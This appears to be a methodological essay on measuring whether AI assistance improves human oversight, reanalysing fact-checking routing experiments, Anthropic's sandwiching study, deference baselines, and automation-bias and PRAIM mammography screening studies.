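For the second wave, the team split a pool of raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others had a different form of assistance. All ten rated the same 611 sentences, those with AI confidence of 0.75 or lower, over the same period. Sentence difficulty and timing therefore can't explain differences between the groups, though the raters may have differed.

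Only one of the nine forms of assistance produced a significant gain on the 280 hardest sentences. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations ("evidence") but not its reasoning or verdict. Individual raters with this form scored 73.3%. The unaided group's score is 69.3% in a chart caption but 67.3% in the appendix. The lower figure fits the study's other numbers better, so the gain may have been 6 points instead of 4.

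This result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.023 would normally be. If none of the nine forms had any effect, and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The largest of nine estimates is also likely to be too high, just as items chosen for extreme scores regress to the mean. The team also tried paying raters a bonus for accuracy. Raters with evidence then scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%. This gain was similar but not statistically significant, and the assisted group worked a week later than the unaided group.

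Routing also affects which form of assistance works best. When the AI was right, evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and a display that added the AI's reasoning and verdict raised it to 86%. When the AI was wrong, evidence made little difference (64.0% against 61.5%), but the fuller display's overall score implies that accuracy fell to about 45%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the fuller display's gains and losses nearly canceled out.

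If each display had the same effects on other sentences, the fuller display would be better on any set of sentences where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 92% of the 1,638 sentences that the system did not send to people. A researcher who tested both displays on all the sentences could therefore pick the one that is worse for the sentences people would actually get.

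### Hard sentences compared with all sentences

The study's main accuracy figures for individual raters come from four rounds of work:

| Round | Raters had | All 1,918 sentences | 280 hard sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | No AI | 75.1% | – |
| Second wave | No AI | – | 67.3% or 69.3% |
| Second wave | Evidence | – | 73.3% |
| Follow-up | Evidence | – | 75.1% |
| Last wave | No AI | 82.7% | 74.1% |
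| Last wave | Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | – | 70.0% |

The second wave's 73.3% is lower than the first wave's 75.1%, even though evidence helped. The equation for splitting an observed difference gives an assistance effect of +4.0 points and a selection term of 69.3 − 75.1, or −5.8 points. With the lower unaided figure, they are +6.0 and −7.8.

The unaided figures come from different sentences and different waves, so the selection term here combines the effects of both. Within the last wave, unaided raters scored 82.7% on all the sentences and 74.1% on the hard ones, so the difference in difficulty alone lowered scores by 8.6 points.

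*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports results that could mislead in the same way. Unaided raters, scored individually, got 43.5% of the full test set right. On the items where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, people scored 28.4% unaided and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers. Comparing 38.3% with 43.5% would suggest that assistance lowered accuracy by about 5 points, when it raised accuracy by about 10 points on the items where it was given.

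### How much raters improved between waves

Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last, a bigger change than the evidence display produced in the second wave. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Accuracy would also have risen if weaker raters had dropped out of the pool. Raters may also have taken more care, since they averaged 13.0 sentences per hour across the last wave's four conditions, compared with 25.2 in the first wave. Three of those four conditions included assistance, which slows raters down, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

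The size of the improvement also depends on which figures are used. The first wave's majority-vote accuracy on all sentences is 80.6% in the main text but 84.7% in the appendix. The last wave's was 85.8%, so majority-vote accuracy rose by either about 5 points or about 1. The two waves also had different numbers of votes per sentence (5.5 and 3.6), so individual scores better measure how much raters changed.

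Practice can affect time as well as accuracy. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeling texts for techniques of social influence took an average of 6.56 minutes per text in the first round and 5.86 in a repeat round. If they had been given an AI tool with no effect for the second round, it would have appeared to cut labeling time by 11%.

### The 91.3% and the 89.3%

The study's main result is that routing scored 91.3% on the full set with evidence-assisted raters, against 89.3% with unaided raters. The assisted ratings came from a follow-up with the evidence display, which the team ran because the second wave had too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help. Everyone who had taken part before could join, and 264 people did. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided raters of the first wave. The hard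 sentences made up 14.6% of the full set, so this 13-point difference raised the whole system's score by 2 points.

The follow-up had no unaided group, so the assisted raters differed from the first-wave raters in more than their access to evidence. They had more practice, had chosen to return, and saw only the 611 lower-confidence sentences, whereas the first-wave raters saw the hard sentences mixed in with many easier ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain (p = 0.001), but the p-value doesn't rule out these other explanations. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could be one reason for the high score.

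Medical researchers have the same problem in platform trials, which add new treatments over time and compare them with a shared control group. Patients who joined the control group before a treatment entered the trial are "non-concurrent controls" for that treatment. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* explains that including them can bias the comparison if outcomes change over time, for example because standard care improves. In the DeepMind study, the unaided raters in the first wave are non-concurrent controls for the follow-up.

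The other waves give a rough idea of what a concurrent control group would have shown. Unaided individuals scored 67.3% on the hard sentences before the follow-up, according to the appendix, and 74.1% after it. Assisted individuals scored 75.1% during the follow-up. If unaided accuracy at that time was between 67.3% and 74.1%, the evidence raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points. A system that uses one rater per hard sentence would then gain 0.1 to 1.1 points. The evidence display may well have helped, but the 2-point difference is a poor estimate of how much.

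### What happened in the last wave

The last wave ran four conditions at the same time on all 1,918 sentences, with an average of 471 people in each. Using majority votes, the routed system scored 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% when raters saw evidence, 89.3% when they also saw reasoning and a verdict, and 88.9% when they saw the AI's confidence too. All four scores were higher than the AI's 87.7%.

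The unaided system was thus a full point better than in the first wave, even with fewer votes per sentence, and that point is half of the headline gain. Changes in the raters were clearly large enough to matter, but practice didn't necessarily account for half of the gain, because the raters of the last wave had more practice than those of the follow-up.

The comparison within the last wave is good evidence that the fullest display did harm. Individual raters scored 70.0% on the hard sentences with it and 74.1% without AI (p = 0.004). The effect on the system was larger, since its scores imply that majority votes on these sentences were right about 69% of the time with the fullest display and 78% without AI. Voting raised accuracy by about 4 points without AI but did not raise it with the display. Votes correct errors only when raters make different ones, and people who see the same wrong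 verdict tend to make the same error. Tests of systems that use majority votes should therefore compare those votes, not just individual scores.

The evidence display made no significant difference in the last wave. Jain and colleagues conclude that even the best assistance stops helping as raters improve. This is plausible, but it again depends on comparing waves. The estimated benefit fell by little more than the typical error of such a comparison, so the true benefit may have been smaller than estimated in the second wave, or still present in the last. Raters in the last wave could also take part in several conditions, so some unaided raters may have learned from the evidence display.

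Comparisons within waves support three findings, some more strongly than others. Routing hard sentences to people beat the AI alone in both the first and last waves. Showing practiced raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them worse, and showing evidence to less practiced raters probably made them better. No comparison within a wave shows that evidence raises the whole system's accuracy by 2 points.

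### Routing on other tasks

Later studies that chose their cutoffs on separate items found smaller gains from routing. Xu and colleagues used 40% of their items to set the cutoffs and tested them on the other 952. Routing scored 69.3% and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference of about four items. The team estimates that its study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so routing by confidence was like routing at random.

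Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, and type of human rating. Even with the routing rule that scored best on the test items for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI alone and the people alone. This is discouraging, because picking the best rule after seeing the scores should have inflated routing's results. The DeepMind system worked because its AI was usually right when it was confident, and people were more accurate than the AI when it wasn't. Researchers have to check both conditions on each new task.

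### When people know the AI has passed an item to them

Many evaluations of routing are simulations. Researchers collect human and AI verdicts separately, then calculate what a combined system would have scored. DeepMind's 89.3% comes from a simulation in which raters checked every sentence and the routing happened afterwards in the analysis. In a real system, people would know they were getting the items the AI was unsure about, which could change how they judge them.

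*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes experiments with wildlife conservation data in which people were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had passed an item to them but weren't shown its prediction. But in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who were told that the AI had withheld its prediction made significantly more false negative errors (missed cases that needed action). A simulation based on separately collected verdicts would not detect either effect.

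### Comparing whole policies

In a fair test of routing, the researcher divides items into bands by the AI's confidence before anyone rates them. She chooses the cutoffs using other items, or at least confirms them on new ones. Within each band, she randomly assigns item-rater pairs to assisted or unassisted rating, so that both conditions cover the same mix of confidence levels. Both conditions should run over the same weeks with the same eligibility rules, and she should tell raters what they would be told in real use.

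The study should include some high-confidence items, even if the current policy never sends them to people. Without them, the researcher can't tell how many high-confidence errors people would catch or whether a higher cutoff would be better. A modest random sample is enough for a first estimate, and these items can make up a smaller share of the study than of real work. Low-confidence items should make up a larger share than they do in real work, because most differences between policies involve those items.

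This oversampling means that the researcher can't just average the study's results. She has to weight each band by how common it is in real work. In this invented example, the study has 300 items from each band:

| AI's confidence | Share of real work | AI alone | People, unaided | People, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Middle | 25% | 80% | 78% | 83% |
| High | 60% | 96% | 86% | 90% |

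When the bands are weighted by their real shares, having assisted people check everything scores 86.2%, slightly below the 86.6% for the AI alone. Averages over the 900 items reverse this ranking, with assisted people at 83.0% and the AI at 78.7%. Sending only the low band to people scores 88.1% if they are unaided and 89.0% if they are assisted. Assistance adds 6 points on the items people check, but only 0.9 points to the overall score, because those items are 15% of the total. Sending assisted people the middle band too would raise the score to 89.8%, but they would have to check 40% of all items.

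Measuring the effect within bands and then weighting it also requires much less data. A 4-point gain on DeepMind's hard sentences is a gain of about 0.6 points for the whole system. Detecting it on the hard sentences takes about 2,000 independent judgements per side. Comparing the overall accuracy of the two complete systems on separate batches of sentences would take about 44,000 sentences per side, over 6,000 of which would go to people. Most of the extra noise would come from sentences that both systems leave to the AI.

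An organization that already sends only some items to people may have no AI verdicts for those items. Palomba and colleagues suggest using regression discontinuity, which compares items just above the cutoff with items just below it. If items with confidences of 0.61 and 0.63, on either side of the cutoff, are about equally difficult, a jump in accuracy between them measures the effect of sending an item to a person. This estimate applies only near the cutoff, and many of the estimates on the team's real datasets were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If the people also had assistance, the jump combines the effects of human judgement and assistance, and separating them requires an unaided group on the same side of the cutoff.

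## Comparing assisted people with the AI alone

Even if a study matches its tasks perfectly, assigns assistance at random and loses no data, readers can still mistake its result for better oversight. Suppose people working alone judge 55% of answers correctly and an AI judges 75% correctly. If assisted people copy the AI every time, they score 75%, and the study correctly reports an uplift of 20 percentage points. But these people provide no oversight, because they repeat all of the AI's mistakes, and a developer could get the same verdicts from the AI alone.

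### Three baselines

Comparison with an unaided group shows only whether people do better with the AI than without it. Two other baselines show whether the people contribute anything. The AI-alone baseline is the accuracy of accepting every AI verdict. The simple deference baseline is the accuracy a person would reach by answering the questions she is sure about and copying the AI on the rest, without examining anything the AI wrote.

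All three baselines should cover the same items as the assisted group. Researchers can easily set any of them too low, since unaided people do worse if they have less time than the assisted group or can't search the web, and an AI does worse with a careless prompt.

Researchers should also report accuracy separately for the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong. The AI alone, or a person who accepts its every verdict, scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so assisted people can't beat the AI on the first or do worse than it on the second. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, seeing the AI's verdict helped raters on the sentences it got right and hurt them on the ones it got wrong.

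### Sandwiching and Anthropic's 2022 experiment

To test oversight, researchers need questions that the participants can't reliably answer but someone else can, because otherwise no one could grade the results. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which means choosing tasks on which an AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then check how well the participants did.

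Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. The 52-billion-parameter model was far weaker than today's assistants, but people still cite the experiment as evidence that simple oversight methods work. It used two question sets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, for which participants had five minutes instead of the usual 15 to 30.

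| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best of 20 reasoned answers | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four people with AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assisted people beat both unaided people and the AI on both sets. Their lead over the AI depends on how the AI was prompted. On exam questions, they lead by 18 points over the AI asked directly, but by only 10 over a version that reasoned step by step 20 times and kept the answer a separate model scored highest. Participants often asked the AI to go through its reasoning, so part of their contribution was better prompting, a skill that an AI that reasons before answering doesn't need from a person.

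The AI's scores come from the full question sets, while each human score comes from a random sample of 100 questions. The AI's accuracy on 100 random exam questions would typically differ from its accuracy on the full set by almost 5 points. If participants relied heavily on the AI, a sample that was easy for the AI would have been easy for them too. The 10-point lead is about twice that difference, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it, but scoring the AI on the same 100 questions would have removed the doubt.

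Participants also became too confident. Their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% without the AI to 80% with it, more than their accuracy did. On 84 of the 100 questions, the four participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. This happened even though participants saw the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when people oversee an AI on questions nobody has answered yet. They don't seem to have learned much from this feedback, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

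### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

Beating both the person alone and the AI alone sounds like proof that the person is evaluating the AI's answers, but simple deference can do it too. Suppose that a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions for certain and copies the AI on the rest. If the AI's accuracy, a, is the same whether or not she knows the answer, the pair scores:

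k + (1 − k)a

With k = 0.2 and a = 0.65, that is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72. If the questions have four options and she guesses when she doesn't know, she would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40 alone. The pair outscores both her and the AI, although she has not found any flaws in the AI's reasoning. Its 7-point lead over the AI comes entirely from questions whose answers she already knew and the AI would have got wrong (0.2 × 0.35). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same behavior would give a lead of 1 point.

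The formula fits the 2022 exam results surprisingly well. An unaided score of 57.2% on four-option questions is what people would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they instead used the answers of an AI that is right 57.2% of the time for the rest, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%.

The calculation shows that people could score 75% without evaluating the AI's answers, but it doesn't prove that they were deferring. The AI was probably more accurate on the questions people knew than on the rest, since some questions are easy for everyone. If it was right on 70% of the questions they knew, people who simply deferred would score only 70%. With the more careful prompting, however, the formula predicts 80%.

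On exam questions, combining four people's answers by vote added 9 points when they worked alone but less than 3 when they had the AI. Like DeepMind's raters who saw the AI's verdict, the assisted participants probably shared many of their mistakes, as they would if they were copying the same AI. On the reading questions, voting added only 1 point for people alone but 9 for people with the AI. With 100 questions per condition, these differences are imprecise, but they suggest that participants used the AI differently on the two sets.

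The participants' notes suggest the same. On the reading questions, they asked the AI for a quotation that contained the answer, then checked for themselves whether it was in the story and answered the question. On the exam questions, they had no source to consult, and learned to trust the AI on facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. The reading results are therefore better evidence of oversight, although having the story also makes the task less like checking an expert's claims.

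### Longer conversations and harder questions

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the AAAI conference paper *Confirmation Bias*, proposed that some of the 2022 gains likely came from participants simply deferring to the AI. They reanalyzed the original conversations and found that participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they answered correctly, compared with 5.6 on those they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed a larger gap, 3.6 messages against 5.8. On the reading questions, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy in either dataset.

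Difficulty can also confound comparisons between long and short conversations with the AI. People may talk longer about harder questions, so longer conversations could go with worse answers even if cross-examining the AI exposes its errors. In an invented example, a long conversation raises accuracy from 85% to 90% on easy questions and from 50% to 60% on hard ones. Participants have long conversations about 20 of 100 easy questions and 80 of 100 hard ones. They will then be right on 78% of the questions they discuss briefly and 66% of those they discuss at length, so long conversations seem to lower accuracy by 12 points even though they raise it on both kinds of question.

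The reanalysis does not rule this out. The appendix that describes it, in the extended version *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), compares message counts with accuracy and mentions no adjustment for question difficulty. The tests also treat about 400 answers as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions, so the p-values of 0.013 and below 0.001 are probably too small.

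The same data allow a better test. All four participants answered every question in the assisted set, so an analyst could check whether the person who talked longest about a question was less likely to get it right than the other three. This would hold the question fixed, though not what each person knew about it. An analyst could also check how often participants' final answers matched the one the AI gave when asked directly, and what happened when that answer was wrong.

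Participants who sent no messages were highly accurate, presumably because they knew the answers. This is good evidence for one half of simple deference, that people answer for themselves when they know the answer, but little evidence for the other half, that they copy the AI when they don't. Participants who did consult the AI on exam questions often sent several messages and restarted the conversation to see whether its answer changed, which people wouldn't do if they had decided to copy it. It is still unclear whether this questioning improved their answers.

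### Questions that few participants could answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge could help very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants made a first guess, discussed the question with OpenAI's now-obsolete GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the AI was usually right but not always. When asked directly before the experiment, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

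Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%, while the AI alone scored 75%. AI assistance produced a gain of 16 points by the usual comparison of final answers with first guesses, but participants would have scored 4 points higher still if they had accepted every AI answer.

Assisted participants also scored lower than they would have by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. An unaided score of 55% on two-option questions corresponds to knowing 10% of the answers and guessing the others. If the AI is right on 75% of those others, deferring to it gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75, or about 78%. This standard may be too demanding, because it assumes that people can tell what they know. When participants said they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time.

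The number of AI errors that people corrected is more informative. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the AI had got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues counted 72 correct final answers to these questions. That is 37.5%, which is lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants were right on about 82% of the questions that the AI got right.

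Only 40 of the 72 were cases of oversight. In these, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining what it told them, or both, so they corrected about one in five of the AI's errors by questioning it. In another 20, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant could get it right by agreeing. This is regression to the mean, as with the CriticGPT bugs. The other 12 had explanations such as prior knowledge or an apparent misclick, or the participant had learned nothing useful.

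Half of the participants had first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers' planned test showed no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. When the AI was wrong, the people who had read the arguments were more accurate than the others (p < 0.001), with no sign of a matching loss when it was right. This is promising, but the researchers had not planned to split the results this way. The arguments also made people move less towards the AI's answer in general, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall than the other group's.

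A study that records people's first answers, before they see the AI's, can measure simple deference directly. For each question, the researcher uses the person's first answer if the person was sure of it, and the AI's answer otherwise. The score of these combined answers is the baseline that assisted people have to beat, and calculating it requires no assumption about independence or guessing. However, people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to accept the AI's, so the study would measure a slightly different way of working.

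### The same questions with time for research

The main experiment used similar questions but gave people much more opportunity to check the answers. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. A random half also received a list of AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

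Participants with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for checking the AI's wrong answers were likely to help a non-expert. Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct" after finding nothing that specifically disputed it.

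Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and scored 73% on average. The group was small and not part of the randomized comparison, but its result makes the earlier 16-point gain from AI assistance look less impressive. That gain was measured against people's first guesses, and a different AI added about 1 point when the comparison was 20 minutes with a search engine.

People who had both the AI's answer and a search engine scored about 74%, but the combination could have done much better. If the AI's errors and those of the people working alone were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 93% of the questions (1 − 0.25 × 0.27). The assisted people's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, compared with 12 for the people without AI. Two of the ten unassisted people scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people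 in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Deference to the AI would produce this pattern, because everyone who copies its answers gets the same score, which is higher than the weakest people would get alone and lower than the strongest would.

### Showing the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues report a case in which assisted people narrowly beat the AI. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, individuals who saw its two most likely answers scored 38.3%, 10 points higher than without them. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. By majority vote, the assisted people got 47 questions right, compared with the AI's 46.

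Splitting the questions by whether the AI's top answer was right shows where the improvement came from:

| | People unaided | Shown two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

The AI was right on 38% of the questions, but these account for 6.6 of the 9.9 points gained overall. The other 3.3 come from the questions it got wrong, where some people may just have picked the AI's second answer. Participants adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and those who did were right less often (22.0%) than those who rejected it (28.9%).

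Xu and colleagues conclude that assistance mainly helped people recognize correct suggestions. Their results give this some support but don't establish it. The gain was significant where the AI was right (p = 0.006) and not where it was wrong (p = 0.213), but this doesn't show that the two gains differ. The 12-point gap between them is about 1.7 times its standard error, even assuming all the answers were independent, and they weren't, because about three people answered each question.

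The instructions let the "unaided" people use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. If many of them used a chatbot, the study measures the benefit of showing people these two answers instead of letting them find their own help, and the benefit of having any AI at all could be larger.

### How the share of AI errors drives the score

An overall score depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong in the test. If e is the share of items that the AI gets wrong, c is people's accuracy where it is right, and r is their accuracy where it is wrong, then:

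accuracy = (1 − e)c + er

The AI alone scores 1 − e. Assisted people beat it only if the errors they correct, er, outnumber the correct verdicts they spoil, (1 − e)(1 − c). Solving for e gives the break-even point:

e = (1 − c) / (1 − c + r)

For the people who saw GPT-5-mini's two answers, c is 0.609 and r is 0.246, so the break-even point is an AI error rate of 61%. The AI was wrong on 62% of the questions, so the people did slightly better than the AI alone. On a set with slightly fewer AI errors, people with the same c and r would have done worse than the AI alone.

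Researchers often have good reasons to include many AI errors. If an AI is wrong on 5% of items, a set of 200 contains only about ten errors, and an estimate of r from ten items could easily be off by 15 points. Some experiments on debate between AIs have an AI adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so they measure c and r equally well. The overall score from such a set is misleading when people quote it as if it applied to ordinary work.

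*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows how much the score can change. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists put mammograms into standard diagnostic categories with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of the mammograms with correct suggestions and 45.5% of those with wrong ones. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

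The table applies the formula to these readers and to the two studies above, first at each study's AI error rate and then at 5%, where the AI alone would score 95%.

| People | AI right (c) | AI wrong (r) | AI errors (e) | People's score | AI alone | People's score if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing law, medicine and Lojban with GPT-3.5 | 82% | 38% | 25% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Shown GPT-5-mini's two answers | 61% | 25% | 62% | 38.3% | 37.7% | 59% |
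| Very experienced mammogram readers | 82% | 46% | 30% | 71% | 70% | 80% |
| Inexperienced mammogram readers | 80% | 20% | 30% | 62% | 70% | 77% |

In the test, the very experienced readers scored slightly higher than the AI suggestions they received. If the AI's error rate were 5%, they would score about 15 points lower than the AI, even if they responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the test. When the AI makes fewer errors, its own score rises more than any of the four groups' scores, though the groups' gains might look like better oversight.

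Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which may be the wrong way to judge an overseer. If people who behave like those in the first row reviewed 1,000 AI answers, 50 of them wrong, they would correct about 19 of the errors and overturn about 169 correct answers. Their review would do more harm than good if both kinds of mistake were equally serious, but it would be worthwhile if letting an error through were more than nine times as bad as overturning a correct answer.

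Reweighting also assumes that c and r stay the same when the error rate changes, which is unlikely. People who rarely see an AI make a mistake have less reason to look for one, so r would probably fall and c might rise. The kinds of item can change too. The 59% in the second row is probably too low, because the study used only questions on which the AI was unsure, and people also find most ordinary questions easier. Researchers who need a result for a particular error rate should ideally test people close to that rate, although measuring r will then take many more items.

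### Mammograms chosen for the AI's mistakes

A 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* went further in including AI errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract of the work, describes how ten readers from Britain's breast screening program interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI's markings. By design, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, missing 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marking 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

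On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images (0.44 instead of 0.47). AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers as calling the results "consistent with behaviors associated with automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

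The AI missed 35% of the cancers in the set, so a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by about 11 points. To offset this, the AI's markings would have to raise sensitivity on the other 65% by 17 points. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, the same fall would lower overall sensitivity by about 3 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the rest would offset it. These figures are approximate because the study reports medians, but they show that a large drop in sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses could accompany either a net harm or a net benefit in ordinary screening.

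Deference explains the missed cancers well but not the healthy cases, where the AI's false alarms should have led readers to recall more women. Instead, specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%. Readers recalled fewer women both when the AI missed a cancer and when it raised a false alarm. A general reluctance to recall in the second round would produce both changes, and the design can't rule this out because every reader worked without AI first, as in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. Readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help test this explanation, because a general reluctance should lower sensitivity there too.

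Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, says that the radiologists maintained good specificity on the false alarms. But their specificity was 39%, so they still wanted to recall about six in ten of these healthy women. The 39% was an improvement on a very low starting point, and the cases were evidently hard for people as well as for the AI.

People don't always trust an AI too much. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader saw either an AI's first opinion or another person's. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. In the terms used above, both r and e were higher with the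 AI.

The AI and the human first readers made their mistakes on different mammograms, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. That could explain the higher r even if readers were no more skeptical of the AI. To test this, researchers could show two groups of readers the same wrong opinion, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague.

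## Estimating the effect when people choose when to use AI

An organization that never randomized AI use may still have records of thousands of reviews, some done with AI and some without. It can use them to estimate what the AI contributed, provided the records show why reviewers used the AI when they did. One large and unusually well-documented attempt is the PRAIM study of breast cancer screening, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The study analyzed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to read it in a viewer with AI support or in their usual software.

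### How the radiologists chose

In German screening, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The AI, made by the Berlin company Vara, scored every examination in the study, and its viewer tagged the least suspicious ones as "normal" in the list of waiting cases. For the most suspicious ones, the viewer had a "safety net" that displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look if a radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious.

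The AI tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, but only 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues call the cause "reading behavior bias", which they learned about during the study from feedback sessions with radiologists. Radiologists could see the tags before they picked a viewer. Some used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because a consensus conference goes more smoothly if everyone has marked the images in the same software, and because for part of the study the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once.

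The control group therefore had more cancers to find, which made the AI look less useful. The researchers had to change their planned analysis, so they tried several statistical methods on simulated data and kept the only one that removed the bias and still had enough power. Hiding the tags until a radiologist had committed to a viewer would have prevented much of the problem.

### Raw and adjusted results

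The top and bottom rows of this table are the study's raw and adjusted results, per 1,000 women. The middle row comes from applying the study's weighting method to its published counts, but adjusting only for the normal tag.

| Adjusted for | Cancers found, AI | Cancers found, control | Difference | Recalls, AI | Recalls, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
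| Tag only | 7.0 | 5.6 | +23% | 47.2 | 36.8 | +28% |
| Tag and readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The difference in how suspicious the images were hid most of the AI's apparent benefit. Among untagged examinations, which included nearly all the cancers, the AI group found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 and the control group found 12.5. A larger share of the control group's examinations were untagged, so its overall detection rate was close to the AI group's.

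But the tag can't explain why the AI group recalled more women, since adjusting for it makes that difference larger. The difference disappears only when the analysis also accounts for the "reader set", the combination of radiologists who read an examination. Most likely, radiologists who often used the AI recalled more women whether or not they used it, or worked at sites where more women needed further tests. The study shows that the raw 16% increase was misleading, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces recalls, because the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from −6.5% to +1.7%.

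The counts also show a possible sign of deference to the AI. Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the control group (0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists who used the AI viewer may have looked less carefully at images tagged as normal. They may also have moved a tagged image to their usual software when they noticed something odd, which would produce the same pattern even if they looked just as carefully. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers (p is about 0.06).

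When patients choose, the bias can go the other way. RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) describes a program at ten American practices in which women could pay extra for AI-supported screening. Radiologists found 43% more cancers per woman among those who paid. The researchers attributed 21 percentage points of this to the program and 22 to higher-risk women enrolling more often. The 21 points aren't purely an effect of AI, because an expert also read the mammogram whenever the first radiologist and the AI disagreed.

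### Drawing the causal graph

Before calculating anything, the analyst draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences. A simplified version of PRAIM's graph has these arrows:

- cancer → AI's tag → choice of viewer
- cancer → cancer found
- reader set → choice of viewer
- reader set → cancer found
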